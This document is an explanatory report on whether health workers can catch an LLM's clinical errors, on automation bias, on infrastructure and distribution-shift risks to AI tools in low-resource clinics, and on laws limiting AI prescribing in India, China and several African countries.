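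Nigeria's community health extension workers have less training in diagnosis than doctors, so it is more doubtful that their review protects patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 of these workers, with 660 patients, at two private clinics in the city of Kano.

The researchers tested the LLM's advice without letting it affect patients' treatment. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading the LLM's comments. Neither plan was carried out. A physician independently saw and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, to check some decisions against laboratory results.

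The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41% after getting the LLM's advice. They said the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and reported an error by it in only 0.5%.

The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement in the plans that health workers revised after reading the LLM's comments. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. These ratings come from 450 later patients because a software fault meant the early comparisons weren't properly blinded. The revised plans left out a necessary medicine slightly less often, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless. The laboratory results support that criticism, since only one of the 27 anaemia tests that workers added after reading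 the LLM's comments was positive.

In one case, a health worker made a sound plan worse. The LLM's advice was to start malaria treatment only after a positive test, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria, but the revised plan included no way to confirm it.

The researchers also used another LLM, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations by whether each would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The advice averaged 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of the recommendations, 53% would have moved the plan towards the physician's, 35% would have moved it away, and the rest had no clear direction. Workers followed about a third of them. They followed 37% of those that moved the plan towards the physician's and 30% of the others, which is barely better than choosing at random.

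The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since physicians in this study missed most cases of anaemia, just as the workers did. But if workers could recognise bad advice, the gap should have been much larger than seven points.

### Why academic reviewers saw an improvement

Three academic doctors in Kano read the written plans for 59 of the patients, again without knowing which plans the LLM had influenced. The share of plans in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance.

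Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often led workers to do more about it, and the academic doctors gave the revised plans more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest two explanations. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the strokes and heart attacks that untreated high blood pressure would cause years later. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the treatment wouldn't solve the problem they came in with, or that the patients were unlikely to keep taking it.

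The LLM's instructions were to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Someone who reads only the notes sees a dangerous reading and a plan that now deals with it, while a physician who has met the patient may be thinking about the painful leg she came in about.

The 59 cases can't settle who was right. The researchers chose them because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so they don't represent the other patients. But the disagreement matters for the Kenyan results, because the reviewers who found better diagnoses and treatment plans there were also reading notes. An LLM that comments on a note will tend to make the note more complete. Someone who has seen the patient can more easily judge whether it has also improved the decision.

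### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A poor reviewer can make decisions worse by rejecting good advice. Suppose a machine's advice is right with probability a, and a health worker follows it with probability f₁ when it is right and f₀ when it is wrong. When she rejects the advice, her own decision is right with probability h₁ if the advice was right, since more than one treatment may be suitable, and h₀ if the advice was wrong.

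If she follows wrong advice, the decision is wrong. That leaves three ways for the final decision to be right:

- The advice is right and she follows it, with probability af₁.
- The advice is right and she rejects it, but she makes another right decision, with probability a(1−f₁)h₁.
- The advice is wrong, she rejects it and she makes a right decision, with probability (1−a)(1−f₀)h₀.

Without her, the decision is right with probability a. Subtracting a from the sum of the three shows that review beats the machine alone only if

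(1−a)(1−f₀)h₀ > a(1−f₁)(1−h₁)

The left side is the share of decisions in which the health worker corrects the machine's mistake, and the right side is the share in which she replaces the machine's correct decision with a wrong one. The numbers below are invented and refer to 1,000 decisions.

| Machine and reviewer | f₁ | f₀ | h₁ | h₀ | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoilt | Right after review |
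|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right 900 times; worker accepts everything | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Machine right 900 times; unsure worker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | 72 | 848 |
| Machine right 900 times; discerning worker | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 42 | 9 | 933 |
| Machine right 600 times; unsure worker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80 | 48 | 632 |

The unsure worker rejects wrong advice much more readily than right advice, but she still does more harm than good when the machine is right nine times in ten. In 1,000 cases, she has 900 chances to spoil a right decision and only 100 to correct a wrong one. Her review helps only if the machine is right less than about 71% of the time. A reviewer who was useful when a ministry bought its software may therefore become a hindrance after an upgrade, unless she also gets better at telling when the software is wrong.

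The inequality reduces to h > a if a worker can't tell good advice from bad (f₁ = f₀) and her own decision has the same probability h of being right in both cases. Her review then helps only if she is right more often than the machine. The Kano workers weren't far from this case, since they followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 30% of the others, but nobody measured their h₁ and h₀.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but in a clinic some do more harm than others. The unsure worker spoils 72 correct decisions and fixes 20 wrong ones. Her review would still be worthwhile if the mistakes she fixed were, on average, more than 3.6 times as harmful as those she introduced. This could be true of a worker who often gives a slightly inferior antibiotic but always notices when a child can't drink.

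The formula also assumes that the machine is equally accurate with or without the worker. In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, a human questioned and examined the patient, then wrote the note that the LLM read. If nobody did that, the LLM's accuracy would probably fall.

Trials have compared doctors using an LLM with the LLM alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use an LLM scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians using it must have lost much of its advantage. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI again didn't clearly outperform AI alone. Both trials used written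 cases, so the physicians had no patient to question or examine.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias, in terms of the inequality, is a high f₀. Experimenters measure it by giving people advice that they know to be wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be very poor, and radiologists might soon stop trusting it.

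Citations, which are meant to help a reviewer check an LLM's answer, can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then again after seeing an LLM's answer. They kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the LLM was wrong, and switched to the LLM's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right. When they thought a cited source supported the LLM's answer, they accepted right answers more often (77%, compared with 34% otherwise) but resisted wrong ones far less often (35%, compared with 92%).

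Training in how to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the LLM. Some received advice containing errors, and the others received error-free advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar notice from the Saudi university KAUST, reports that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the group given flawed advice. The notice describes the comparison group as unassisted, but that group received the error-free advice. The drop therefore reflects the difference between bad and good advice, and the physicians given bad advice might have done no worse than they would have with no advice.

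A warning can help physicians catch an LLM's mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Some of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a coloured light showing how three other LLMs rated each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because the light relied on other LLMs, it would probably be least useful where all the LLMs make the same mistake.

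Doctors were harder to sway in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

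Almost all of these participants were doctors. Health workers with less training may be easier to mislead. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Both findings are relevant to a community health worker looking at an X-ray score, who is not a specialist and would find the score hard to check.

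### Too much trust and too little

Doctors in the experiments often accepted advice they should have rejected, whereas the more common error among health workers in Nairobi and Kano was to reject advice they should have accepted. The first error can weaken review by raising f₀, and the second by lowering f₁. How a programme presents the advice probably affects which error its health workers make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

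In Nairobi and Kano, the workers had usually settled on at least part of a plan before the LLM commented, which may have made them less willing to change it. The Kano researchers had also trained the workers to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. A clinical officer with patients waiting may also leave an alert alone because acting on it takes time. In the first Penda study, officers with the tool spent a median of 16 minutes on each patient, compared with 13 for those without it, although the later trial found the same median in both groups.

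Pressing clinicians to heed an AI's alerts can also lead them to accept wrong ones. Penda halved the share of visits that ended with a red alert still showing by coaching clinicians and ranking them against their colleagues. Most of the red alerts were sound, so this probably did patients more good than harm. But a clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert also leaves it showing, and looks worse in the rankings. Over time, clinicians could learn to clear alerts whether or not the alerts are right. Penda could avoid this by having a senior clinician review a sample of the rejected alerts and giving credit to clinicians who were right to reject them.

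### What weak review does not prove

Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that American and European regulators and WHO all recommend having clinicians approve AI output, which assumes that clinicians can reliably detect its errors. The evidence from Nairobi and Kano gives little support to that assumption. It also fits Abulibdeh and colleagues' charge that human review reassures people more than it protects them.

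But a safeguard's weakness is a poor reason to remove it if the danger remains. The Kano data allow a rough comparison of the AI's recommendations with and without the workers' screening. The table counts recommendations per 100 patients. Its last two columns show the number that moved a plan closer to the physician's minus the number that moved it further away, first as if every recommendation had taken effect and then for only those the workers chose to follow. The differences are calculated from figures that Abaluck and colleagues report, but the researchers didn't test them for statistical significance.

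| Subject of the recommendation | Closer to physician: made (followed) | Further away: made (followed) | Net gain if all took effect | Net gain after workers chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 49 (25) | 43 (15) | +6 | +10 |
| Laboratory tests | 37 (18) | 49 (22) | −12 | −4 |
| Advice to the patient | 36 (12) | 16 (2) | +20 | +10 |
| History and examination | 73 (18) | 22 (5) | +51 | +13 |

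For medicines and tests, the workers' choices were better than accepting every recommendation would have been, because they rejected enough bad recommendations to make up for the good ones they ignored. For advice to the patient and for the history and examination, they would have matched the physician more closely by doing everything the LLM suggested. Most of the LLM's apparent advantage is in the history and examination (the last row), and software can't achieve that gain alone because somebody has to examine the patient.

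Better notes wouldn't have solved the problem either. Given the physician's own description of each patient, the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's. Newer models, or an LLM that writes a whole plan instead of commenting on someone else's, may do better, but these studies tested neither.

The ministry could use the Kano method to find out. A worker would write a plan alone and then revise it with the software's advice, and the software would write its own plan after questioning the same patient. A physician would then examine and treat the patient, and rate all three plans without knowing who or what had written them. Every patient would still get a physician's care while the ministry learned whether the software does better without the worker.

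## Whether clinics can run such systems safely

Penda's clinics in Nairobi have the electronic records and internet connection that their LLM tool needs. Many rural clinics have neither. A system that works well at Penda could fail in such a clinic because it lacks records or a connection, and if it makes decisions alone, there may be nobody to step in when it fails.

### Nine places where one decision can fail

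Suppose the dispensary in Tanzania lets an online LLM decide whether the coughing two-year-old needs amoxicillin. An assistant with a few weeks' training enters the girl's symptoms on a tablet and acts on the answer without a clinician's review. The girl gets the right treatment only if nine things go right.

| Step | How it can fail | Would the assistant notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The tablet is flat | Yes |
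| Connection | The request doesn't get through | Yes |
| Device | The oxygen meter gives a false reading | Probably not |
| History and examination | The assistant guesses the breathing rate | She may not know that it matters |
| Language | The software mistranslates the mother's word for a convulsion | Rarely |
| Model | The LLM draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts | Rarely |
| Record | Nothing shows that the girl had the same drug last week | No |
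| Referral | The LLM recommends a hospital that the family can't reach | Only if the family tells her |
| Medicine | The dispensary has run out of amoxicillin | Yes |

If each of the nine steps works 95% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all nine work in only 63% of cases (0.95⁹). A perfect model would raise that to 66%. Real failures tend to happen together, since one power cut can stop both the tablet and the connection, so the true figure could be higher.

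The most dangerous failures in an unsupervised system are the ones the assistant can't see. If the tablet's battery is dead, she knows she has no answer and can send the girl elsewhere. But the system will still give an answer when the breathing rate entered is a guess, and that answer looks the same as one based on a measured rate.

Failures at the last step are common. Afrobarometer, a research network, interviewed 45,600 people in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. Of those who had used a public clinic or hospital in the previous year, 71% had experienced a lack of medicines or other supplies, according to Afrobarometer's *Health overtakes unemployment as Africans’ top policy priority* (2026).

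### Electricity and internet

Estimates of how many clinics have electricity vary, partly because researchers count different things. Vinci, Kwong and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* that at least 15% of health facilities in the poorer countries of sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and that only half of the region's hospitals have a reliable supply. A study of 78 low- and middle-income countries, cited in *Powering care at the frontlines* (2026), found that about 60% of facilities lacked reliable electricity. Vinci and colleagues warn that such data are often old and are usually estimates rather than measurements.

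Sensors in three countries give a more exact picture, though of few facilities.

| | Nigeria (93 facilities) | DR Congo (25) | Kenya (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median length of a cut | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Voltage within 10% of the proper level | 27% | 74% | 87% |

Unreliable electricity is more likely to disrupt software that reads X-rays than an LLM on a phone, unless the X-ray machine runs on batteries, like the portable ones in north-east Nigeria. A charged phone or laptop will keep running through a six-minute power cut, but an X-ray machine on mains power will stop, and the wrong voltage can ruin it. Vinci and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 70% of medical devices in poorer countries are broken, unused or unfit for purpose, and poor-quality electricity is one of the main causes of device failure.

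The medians also don't show how long some power cuts last. In DR Congo, a quarter lasted more than 81 minutes. Facilities on the grid in poorer countries lose power for between 50 and 4,600 hours a year, which at the upper end is more than half the year, according to *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for implementing on-site hospital solar power* (2026).

Money could solve much of this fairly quickly. A primary care clinic may need less than 20 kilowatt-hours a day, which solar panels and batteries can supply. SEforALL, an organisation that promotes access to energy, estimates in *World Health Day 2026* (2026) that reliable power for every health facility would cost $4.9 billion, or about $5 for each person affected. The World Bank gives the same estimate for 63 countries. The panels would also need maintenance, and Vinci and colleagues list poor maintenance arrangements among the main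 obstacles.

Data on internet access are much weaker. *Health Data Without Continuity* (Benamara, 2026) quotes Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, chief digital adviser at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), as saying that more than half of Africa's health facilities "are not yet connected to power or to the internet". His figure combines power and internet access, and there seems to be no continent-wide survey that separates them. UNICEF publishes a map of which schools and clinics are online, but no country had shared the locations of its health facilities for the map until The Gambia did in September 2026, according to UNICEF's *The Gambia puts its health facilities on the map*.

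Only 9% of Africans live outside mobile broadband coverage, but another 63% have coverage and don't use mobile internet, according to a report by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, cited in News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage* (2026). The remaining 28% use it. A chatbot for mothers at home would therefore miss most families unless it also worked by ordinary phone call, as Nigeria's CHEWA does for health workers.

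### When a disease becomes rarer

Even in a clinic with good power and a good connection, the software may meet patients unlike those its developers tested it on. The simplest change is in how common the disease is. As in the village where TB was rare, more of the positive results are false when fewer people are ill. Let p be the share of patients who have the disease. The share of positive results that are false alarms is then

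(1 − specificity)(1 − p) / [(1 − specificity)(1 − p) + sensitivity × p]

Suppose that software for reading malaria slides has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and that a clinic uses it on 1,000 people with fever at three different times. The figures are invented.

| | People with malaria | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy season | 400 | 380 | 20 | 60 | 14% |
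| Dry season | 100 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 49% |
| After years of malaria control | 20 | 19 | 1 | 98 | 84% |

The software is the same in every row. In the rainy season, a health worker can reasonably treat everyone who tests positive. After years of successful control, the same rule would give malaria drugs to five people without malaria for every one who has it. A programme that lets the software decide alone has to keep measuring how common malaria is, and raise the threshold or add a second test as the disease becomes rarer.

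### When the patients and the equipment change

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained a program on patients in Oxford to recognise COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, then tested it on past records from four groups of British hospitals and two hospitals in Vietnam. They measured how often the program gives a higher score to a patient with COVID-19 than to one without it. A perfect program would do so every time, and random guessing would do so half the time.

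The best version scored between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain when it used only measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also recorded. It scored 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi, which is barely better than chance.

The results in Ho Chi Minh City also show how a useless program can look good. It flagged 91% of the patients with COVID-19, and about three in four of its flags were correct. But it also flagged 86% of the patients without COVID-19. Since 75% of the patients in the data had the disease, a flag raised a patient's chance of having it only to about 76%.

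Part of the drop in performance came from the kind of hospital. Both Vietnamese hospitals specialised in infectious diseases and took the most severe cases, so the program had to distinguish COVID-19 from other serious infections. In a British emergency department, its score could also reflect easier distinctions, such as between COVID-19 and a broken leg. The study therefore doesn't show how much performance would fall in an ordinary Vietnamese hospital, but it does show that a good result in one kind of hospital is weak evidence of how the program would perform in another.

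Retraining the British program on local patients raised its score to 0.71 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.65 in Hanoi. A program trained from scratch on the same patients scored 0.66 and 0.64. Poorer countries can therefore gain from a foreign model if they have enough good local records to adapt it, but many clinics lack such records.

Equipment also matters. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a commercial eye program built on hospital photographs, which experts took with table-top cameras after using drops to widen patients' pupils. In India, field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras and photographed the eyes of 11,199 people with diabetes without using drops. The program recognised only 63% of the eyes that needed a specialist, and only 30% of the eyes it marked for referral needed one. Serious eye disease is less common in a house-to-house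 survey than in a hospital, which partly explains the 30% figure but can't explain the 63%.

Changing the camera doesn't always harm performance this much. In Thailand's national screening programme, an eye algorithm did better than human graders with all eight camera types in use, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. A ministry can't tell in advance which result it will get, so it has to test the software with its own cameras and staff.

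### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The best-known account of AI software used in real clinics is several years old. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reading could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 clinics. The fieldwork lasted eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

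Google's eye-screening software was designed to reject poor photographs because it might misread them. Nurses were working fast, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. The clinics also had to send the pictures to Google's computers and wait for the results. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

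Other Thai data show similar rates. The study of eight cameras classed 21% of 19,408 images as unusable. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an earlier test of an eye algorithm, reports that 15% of 29,943 images were unusable and that the algorithm's sensitivity was 97% on the rest.

Leaving unusable images out of accuracy figures makes software look more useful to patients than it is. Suppose 100 people have eye disease, and the software can't read the photographs of 20 but finds the disease in 77 of the other 80. If half of the 20 then see a specialist, which is close to the share who attended within a month in the Rwandan trial, the programme finds 87 of the 100 cases. It finds only 77 if none of them go.

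Google's team responded by working with clinic staff on new routines, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues then studied live use in Thailand's health system in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022). Software has improved since, but the remedy included nurses' judgement, which isn't available when a system runs without a qualified person.

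### Models that need no connection

A clinic can avoid slow uploads by running the model on its own computer. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a small LLM built in Soroti, Uganda, with three billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Compressed to less than two gigabytes, it runs on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. It advises a clinician by suggesting questions to ask, then tests, then a likely diagnosis once the results are in. Two of its developers run a company that plans to sell it.

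There is little evidence that the system works. Its developers tested it on ten cases, and it named the right diagnosis first in eight. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within three percentage points would take about 700 cases. The ten cases also came from the same templates as most of the training data. Even on these familiar cases, the system chose the right medical tests only 20% of the time. Walusimbi and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan a study with at least 500 patients.

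The system is also slow. Each step takes about 46 seconds, so all three take over two minutes. Walusimbi and colleagues write that a clinical officer in Soroti may see 80 to 120 patients a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each.

The Ugandan model works offline, so patients' data stay in the clinic and no company can change the model remotely. But it also can't receive corrections or send out error reports. If Uganda changed its malaria guidelines, someone would have to carry a new version to every laptop. Small models also tend to be less accurate, as AfriMed-QA found.

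Language makes the choice harder. The Ugandan model doesn't yet support Kiswahili or Ateso, a language of the Soroti area. A clinical officer can translate for a patient, but a mother using the software alone would have no one to translate. Rwanda is about to test AI tools in more than 50 clinics under the plan by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation. Audace Niyonkuru, the head of a Rwandan AI company, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care", Africanews reported in January 2026.

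In the Rwandan question study, Meditron-70B, which a hospital could run on its own computers, was the only model that couldn't handle Kinyarwanda. For now, a clinic with a poor internet connection may have to choose between a model that works well in the local language and one it can run offline.

### What a system needs if nobody checks its decisions

When software only advises, a competent health worker makes checks that nobody has to build into it. She notices that the patient is a newborn, the photograph is blurred, or yesterday's advice was odd. If nobody reviews the decision, the developers and the health programme have to provide these checks.

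The software first needs a way to stop when a case is outside its scope. For example, a program tested only on adults' X-rays must check the patient's age before it gives a score. Instructing the LLM to stop isn't reliable. Walusimbi and colleagues expect that a model like theirs would answer if asked how much of an antibiotic to give a three-kilogram newborn, even if its instructions forbade it. They therefore wrote ordinary code that blocks questions about doses before they reach the model. Engineers can test such code, and it works the same way after someone replaces the model. It made no errors on 21 test requests, but only nine of those were requests it needed to block. With so few, it could still miss more than a quarter of dangerous requests.

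The software also has to detect bad input. Yang and colleagues found a haemoglobin value of 11 grams per litre in the Vietnamese records, so low that it had probably been entered in the wrong unit. Software can easily reject an impossible number, but not a plausible error, such as 36 breaths a minute for a girl who is taking 44. In the Indian house-to-house survey, the program detected 65% of the unusable photographs and graded the eyes in the other 35% anyway. Stricter settings would catch more of these, but would also turn away more patients, as happened in Thailand.

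A person must take every case that the software rejects. If it rejects one in five patients at a clinic that sees 40 a day, eight patients a day will need someone else. That person may not be there. In Afrobarometer's survey, 56% of recent clinic users had found doctors or other staff absent. A programme should know who will take these cases, and at what hours, before it switches the software on. It also needs a safe default for when nobody answers, such as sending a child with a danger sign straight to hospital.

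New versions of the model need testing before they reach patients. Suppose a programme keeps 500 local cases with known answers, and the old version gets 450 right while the new one gets 460. The new version could have corrected 25 old mistakes and made 15 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve newborns with infections, the update is dangerous despite its higher score. The programme would see this only by comparing the versions case by case. It would also need to keep the old version running during the comparison, which is difficult if a company changes an online model for all its customers at once.

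Finally, the programme has to record what happened to patients. A computer can easily store what someone entered, which version of the model answered and what it recommended, but those records don't show whether the recommendation was right.

### Who would notice that it had begun to fail

Good monitoring is possible and can be fairly cheap. Google's eye software has screened more than 600,000 people in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had experts regrade the images of 4,537 of these people, less than 1% of the total. For severe disease, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It had classed the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none counted as a clinically important miss. Many of the researchers work for Google, but they recommend that everyone who runs such software monitor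 it this way and publish the results. The experts could regrade the images because the programme had stored the photographs, which can be graded again years later.

A decision about a feverish child leaves no such evidence. Suppose 100 dispensaries use software to decide which children need a hospital. Each dispensary sees 1,000 children a year, and 20 of them need to go. An update then lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, so each dispensary misses six of these children a year instead of two. Some of the six get better, some go to another clinic, and one or two may die at home. Nobody working in a single dispensary could tell this from bad luck, even though the number of missed children across all 100 has risen from 200 a year to 600.

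Phoning families would find the problem slowly, because even after the faulty update fewer than one in 100 of the children sent home needed a hospital. The district hospital could find it sooner if each child left the dispensary with a slip of paper showing the software's advice. Staff could then count what share of their severely ill children the software had sent home. If all severely ill children reached the hospital, the faulty update would raise that share from one in ten to three in ten, and staff could see the change within a few dozen admissions. The count would understate the harm by leaving out children who never got there, but it would need no electronic records.

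A programme can also watch for sudden changes in the software's output. If the software normally refers a tenth of children and one week refers a third, either there is an outbreak or something has broken. This is a cheap way to catch a damaged camera or a faulty update that changes many decisions. This check would probably miss the update in the example, since the share of children referred would fall by less than half a percentage point.

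All of these checks require someone to collect the results. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, one AI developer described reviewing the system's answers every day, and others wanted continuous monitoring instead of one-off checklists. Many clinics can't yet supply the data. Benamara describes patients' records in much of Africa as scattered across paper files and separate databases that donors set up for HIV, malaria and maternal health. PATH's *Enhancing Primary Health Care Operational Data Extraction and Transmission* reports critical gaps in how four African countries get data out of their clinics. In late 2025, an Africa CDC expert committee called on governments to digitise at least 90% of primary care systems by 2035 (Africa CDC, 2025).

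Clinics with no clinician have the strongest case for unsupervised software, but they often also lack a network connection for reporting its mistakes. A supervisor could copy the records from each device on a monthly visit. A fault that appeared the day after a visit would then affect a month of patients before anyone outside the clinic could see it.

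## What laws and regulators now allow

Even where a clinic could run an AI system safely, the law may not let the system act alone. India and China explicitly ban AI from prescribing in online care. Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria let only licensed professionals prescribe, which has much the same effect, though their laws on diagnosis and referral are less clear. The United States has gone further towards allowing unsupervised decisions, but only for narrow tasks and under many conditions.

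### Three laws that can each block a decision

If the grandmother who takes blood pressure tablets lived in Kenya, three bodies of law could stop an app from renewing her prescription without a clinician.

Medical-device law controls which products a company may sell for a medical purpose. The company usually has to show a regulator that its product is safe and works, and riskier products need stronger evidence.

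Licensing and prescribing laws control who may practise medicine and order medicines. These laws are separate from device regulation, so approving an AI app as a medical device wouldn't entitle it to prescribe.

Data protection law controls what the company may do with the grandmother's health records. Many countries, following Europe, also give people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. The right usually has exceptions, for instance where a statute authorises the decision.

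Referral is the easiest of the three acts to automate, because telling someone to go to hospital is seldom legally reserved for doctors. Prescribing is the hardest, but many governments make an exception for community health workers, who may give malaria drugs or amoxicillin under a written protocol. A ministry could include the use of software in such a protocol. The worker would then formally make the decision, even if she had no way to judge the software's answer.

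### India's ban, and its gaps

The 2020 *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines*, on the website of India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, state that AI platforms "are not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines". AI may help a registered doctor assess, diagnose and treat a patient, but the doctor must deliver the final advice or prescription directly.

The guidelines define counselling as specific advice to a patient, including advice to have a new test. A chatbot that tells a coughing man to have a sputum test is therefore probably counselling him. The guidelines treat general health education separately, and the ban doesn't mention it, so a chatbot could presumably explain how to avoid mosquito bites.

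India's rules are much looser for doctors who work remotely. Under the guidelines, a doctor may renew enalapril by text message if she has seen the patient in person for the same condition within the past six months. She doesn't have to examine the patient again for every renewal, but a doctor must still issue it.

The ban appears in a chapter on platforms that connect patients with doctors, so it may not cover a chatbot that has no doctors. The guidelines are also part of the doctors' code of ethics, according to the Medical Council of India's *Frequently Asked Questions [FAQs] on Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020), so they bind doctors more directly than software companies. The medical regulator can blacklist a platform, which stops doctors from using it, but this would have little effect on a company that employs no doctors. Such a company still couldn't issue a valid prescription.

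It is also unclear whether chatbots for India's Accredited Social Health Activists are allowed. The guidelines expressly permit AI support only for doctors, whereas these chatbots advise health workers, who then advise patients.

The ban still appears to be in force. India's medical regulator issued new conduct rules in August 2023 but suspended them within the month and returned to the older code, which includes the guidelines. An undated summary by the Indian law firm Fox Mandal lists the ban. The government can approve amendments at any time, so anyone planning a service would need to check for newer ones.

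### Five other countries

China's 2022 rules on online medical care prohibit AI software from replacing doctors in treating patients and ban automatically generated prescriptions. China still promotes diagnostic software for village doctors, because the doctor remains formally in charge.

The table's entries for Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria are based on general laws about medical practice and data, most of which were written without clinical AI in mind. These entries are tentative because professional councils and health ministries may have issued more specific rules.

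| Country | May AI prescribe alone? | May AI diagnose or refer alone? | Right concerning fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No, on telemedicine platforms | It may not advise a patient to have a test on such platforms; unclear elsewhere | No general right |
| China | No, in online care | It may not replace the doctor in online care | Patients may refuse important ones |
| Kenya | Not without an exemption | Unclear for diagnosis; referral is easier to defend | Yes, with exceptions including consent |
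| Rwanda | Not without an exemption | As in Kenya | Yes, with exceptions including consent |
| South Africa | Not without an exemption | As in Kenya | Yes; consent alone isn't an exception |
| Nigeria | Not without an exemption | As in Kenya | Yes, with exceptions including consent |

Consent may be a weak safeguard where a patient has no other care. South Africa puts more of the burden on the state or the company. It requires a fully automated decision about someone's health to have a basis in a contract, a law or an approved code of conduct, with measures to protect the patient.

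WHO's recommendation of software for TB screening doesn't change national law, so a programme that uses the software still has to comply with all three bodies of law. This is fairly easy for TB screening because a health worker or clinician starts the treatment.

### How a chatbot can escape device law

Device laws usually define a medical device by the purpose its maker intends. A company that sells software to find TB on X-rays clearly intends a medical purpose, but one that offers a general-purpose chatbot may not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Those people can therefore get medical advice from a product that no device regulator has examined.

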